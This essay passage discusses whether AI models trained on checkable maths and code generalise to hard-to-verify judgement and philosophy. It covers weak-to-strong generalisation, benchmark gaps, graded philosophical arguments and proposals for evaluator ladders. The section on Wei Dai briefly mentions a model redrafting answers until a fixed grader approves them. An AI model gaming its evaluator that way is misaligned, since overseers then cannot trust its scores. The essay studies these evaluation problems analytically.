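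### Learning from a weaker teacher

Training raises a similar question. If people can give correct answers only to easy questions, or unreliable answers to hard ones, will a capable model trained on those answers learn to do the task properly, or to imitate people, including their mistakes?

The experiment that started this line of research was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI. They used a small model to stand in for the human teacher. The small model labelled a set of questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the training had recovered:

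recovered share = (W − T) / (C − T)

Here T is the teacher's accuracy, W is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the teacher's labels, and C is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If T is 60%, W is 75% and C is 90%, training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap between T and C.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its teacher, closing about half the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This was presumably because GPT-4 already had most of the relevant ability and the labels only had to show which task to perform. It closed much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to judging quality than to knowing facts.

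Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too hopeful. GPT-4's training data included many examples of people doing these tasks, and such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability. Future models may also be much better at predicting human errors than GPT-4 was at predicting GPT-2's, so they might learn to reproduce those errors. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) later reported that letting strong models debate improved a weak teacher's labels. But all of these results come from questions that somebody could check, because experimenters need correct answers to tell whether a student has surpassed its teacher.

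Reasoning models provide a more natural experiment. Developers train them to think at length before replying, relying heavily on mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can mark. If this training teaches them to think well in general, the extra thinking should also help on other kinds of questions. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its sixteen-in-a-row score on mathematical and rule-following questions in *Humanity's First Exam* from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

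*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for philosophical judgement. The researchers asked models to rank criticisms of philosophical positions and compared the rankings with those of experts. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error score fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to questions like these. The models are old now, and newer ones may benefit more from thinking.

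### Are the hard-to-score tasks falling behind?

If training on mathematics and code carries over poorly to tasks that a computer can't mark, progress on those tasks should be slower. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how models perform on both checkable and uncheckable questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated a chart on which time horizons had doubled every four months. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for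 judgement than at coding.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model that is very good at programming may still be unable to think of a worthwhile experiment, and users couldn't tell this from its programming record.

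Real work may show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and the companies' figures may measure something different from the benchmarks. Even if the true ratio is far smaller, a tester relying on benchmarks alone would have trusted the models with much longer tasks than they could handle.

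The opposing case is that the gap is temporary. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. Todd thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. He also thinks models generalise from tasks that are easier to check to those that are harder. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 could not complete any task in a demanding set of legal tasks, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Another benchmark measures research taste by how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result, and progress on it sped up in early 2026. On a collection of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, Todd expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues.

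Todd makes a strong case that models are improving at tasks people used to call unverifiable, but all his examples are tasks that somebody found a way to score. Lawyers can say what a completed legal task looks like, and an experiment that saves computing power has an objective result. Nobody has a comparable way to score a thirty-year forecast or a claim about duties to future people, so a trend line can't show whether progress there is fast, slow or absent. It would be surprising if the improvement stopped exactly where people's ability to measure it stops. But "expert parity" on philosophical arguments would mean only that a model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, and a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

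### Marking philosophy

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer, no accepted method would settle it, and people can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether people have free will is an example. Because Cooper and colleagues can't check answers to such questions, they grade arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, may still agree that a particular objection to it is serious, or that it misses the point.

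Their collection has 951 criticisms of 442 positions, which experts scored for how central the criticised point is, how well the criticism succeeds, and whether it is correct and clear. One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a rival criticism that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

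Claude Opus 4 gave the bad criticism 0.9. It identified the premise as only "grammatically descriptive", but then concluded that the belief had introduced the moral content. Cooper and colleagues say this was a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

Across the whole collection, more capable models ranked the criticisms better. The error measure counts how often a model puts two criticisms in the wrong order, with more weight when the experts' scores are far apart. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ranking. This is some evidence that general ability carries over to philosophical judgement, but Cooper and colleagues point out two reasons it is weaker than it looks. Criticisms written by models are mostly bad and long ones written by the researchers are almost always good, so a model could do well by recognising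 the style. The ratings are also partly subjective, and one expert, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has proposed using checkable questions to choose a way of thinking, instead of trusting a particular model. Bentham's Bulldog explains the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought.

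Developers would train several very capable AI systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, how far they prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data closely, and how they extend lessons from observation to questions that no observation can settle. The developers would see which constitutions do best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the systems trained with the best constitutions. They could also combine the answers of several of these systems to limit the influence of any one system's peculiarities.

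If success on checkable questions carries over, nobody has to judge a philosophical answer. Bentham's Bulldog describes a rough precedent. Evolution selected for survival, not for correct views on time or the external world, yet it produced a general ability to reason that people also use in philosophy. People seem to know some things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the visible universe.

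The precedent is flawed because nobody can count the failures. A list of things that people know without verification contains only beliefs that seem right to them, and it would include any that are false.

Selecting the constitution with the highest score can overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 constitutions, all of them truly 90% accurate, on 300 checkable questions. The best will score about 95% by luck alone. The developer can detect this by testing the winner on a second set of questions, so it matters only if they forget to do so.

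A deeper problem would remain even with unlimited questions. Two constitutions could be identical except that one trusts moral intuitions about particular cases and the other distrusts them. No question in physics or forecasting depends on that difference, so the two would get the same score, and the developer would have no evidence about which to use for deciding what a government owes to people two centuries from now. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reasoning well in checkable fields may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while getting ethics right may depend on starting from the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog still considers the plan about as close as anyone can get, and puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%.

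### A ladder of evaluators

The same essay describes a second plan, which doesn't leave philosophy until the end. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers adjust the systems until they are somewhat better at philosophy than their graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. At each step the graders look for skill, not agreement with their own views. The plan requires that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, as most readers of a great philosopher probably can, and that the AI graders at every later step can do the same.

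The dispute over whether checking is easier than finding matters especially here, because philosophical arguments have no equivalent of a proof checker. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each generation has a 95% chance of correctly judging which successors reason better, and no later generation corrects a mistake, the chance that all ten steps go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A mistake at one step may make the next more likely, because graders pass on their own standards. If Claude Opus 4 had been the first machine on the ladder, it would have given a high mark to the system that made the bad objection to Aunt Dahlia, and that system might then have graded others.

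Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if developers train several lines of AI philosophers and they all reach the same view, that would be a sign the view is true. But today's models learn from much the same writing and share many of their mistakes, so agreement would be weak evidence unless the lines differed in ways that matter. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that skilled reasoning might support several incompatible views equally well, so that the best possible follower of Kant would be neither better nor worse than the best possible utilitarian.

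### Plausible is not the same as true

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, gives a reason why such plans might go wrong even with good graders. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to what one learns. A model could be trained on the evaluating part, since there are plenty of human judgements to learn from, and a computer could then search for the arguments that score highest. Dai thinks this might work, but sees no reason to be confident that the other two parts can be left out without disaster. Those parts are very hard to learn from data, because there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas and nobody can observe how an argument changes someone's standards.

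Serious philosophers once believed logical positivism, the doctrine that statements are meaningful only if they are true by definition or open to empirical test, but hardly any do now. A grader trained on its supporters' judgements would have given high marks to arguments for it, and a powerful search would have found better arguments for it than its supporters ever did. Philosophers abandoned the doctrine because objections changed what they found convincing, but a fixed grader can't change its standards. The search would find whatever the grader wrongly accepts, like a model that redrafts an answer until a reviewer approves it.

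One reader of Dai's post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and testing them against one another and against human reasoning kept out of their training. Dai replied that this could easily miss an error nobody had thought to test for, because the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that people haven't yet realised exist.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators used to get wrong and were slow to improve at first. But anyone can spot a sixth finger, and developers could always photograph more hands. Philosophy has few good examples to learn from, no quick way to produce more, and no easy way to tell how well a model is doing. Dai also worries that models may seem to improve at philosophy more than they really do, because people would then start to trust them.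 A rising score for rating arguments the way experts do could create that impression.

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) raises a different doubt, about the subject matter more than the graders. Hopes that models can go beyond their training data depend partly on truths fitting together, so that some truths can be used to fill gaps and correct errors elsewhere. For example, if Paris is north of Lyon and Lyon is north of Marseille, a model can infer that Paris is north of Marseille and reject a claim that Paris is further south. Queloz draws on philosophers who deny that truths about values form such a system. Honesty and kindness both matter, but no amount of knowledge about each will settle what to tell a dying friend when they conflict. To the extent that this is right, a model can't use coherence to correct its mistakes about values,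 and people have to do more of the deliberating themselves.

Queloz's argument also implies that Shulman's selection method could favor the wrong constitutions. Reasoners who prefer a few simple principles that explain everything do well in physics. If values are plural and conflicting, the constitutions that do best on checkable questions may be the ones most inclined to force ethics into a neat theory. Defenders of Shulman's plan could answer that moral truth may be more systematic than it looks, as nature turned out to be. Philosophers have long argued about whether it is, and that question is itself conceptual.

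Checkable questions are still useful for ruling out methods. A constitution that makes its followers overconfident about elections, or leads them to accept invalid proofs, is a poor choice for ethics, and a developer can discard it without knowing any moral truths. But several equally successful methods may remain that give different answers about future people, and the developer can't use their track records to choose between them.

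Developers could also test directly whether success carries over, using models trained on old text. Much of what is now science was once philosophy, and people in 1800 had no way to settle what matter is made of or how species arise. A developer could select the constitutions that do best on questions people could check in 1800, then see whether they also do best on questions that became checkable later. If they did, that would be the first real evidence that good habits of reasoning carry over to questions that can't yet be checked. It would be weaker evidence about ethics, because the questions science settled may have been the ones most like science to begin with.
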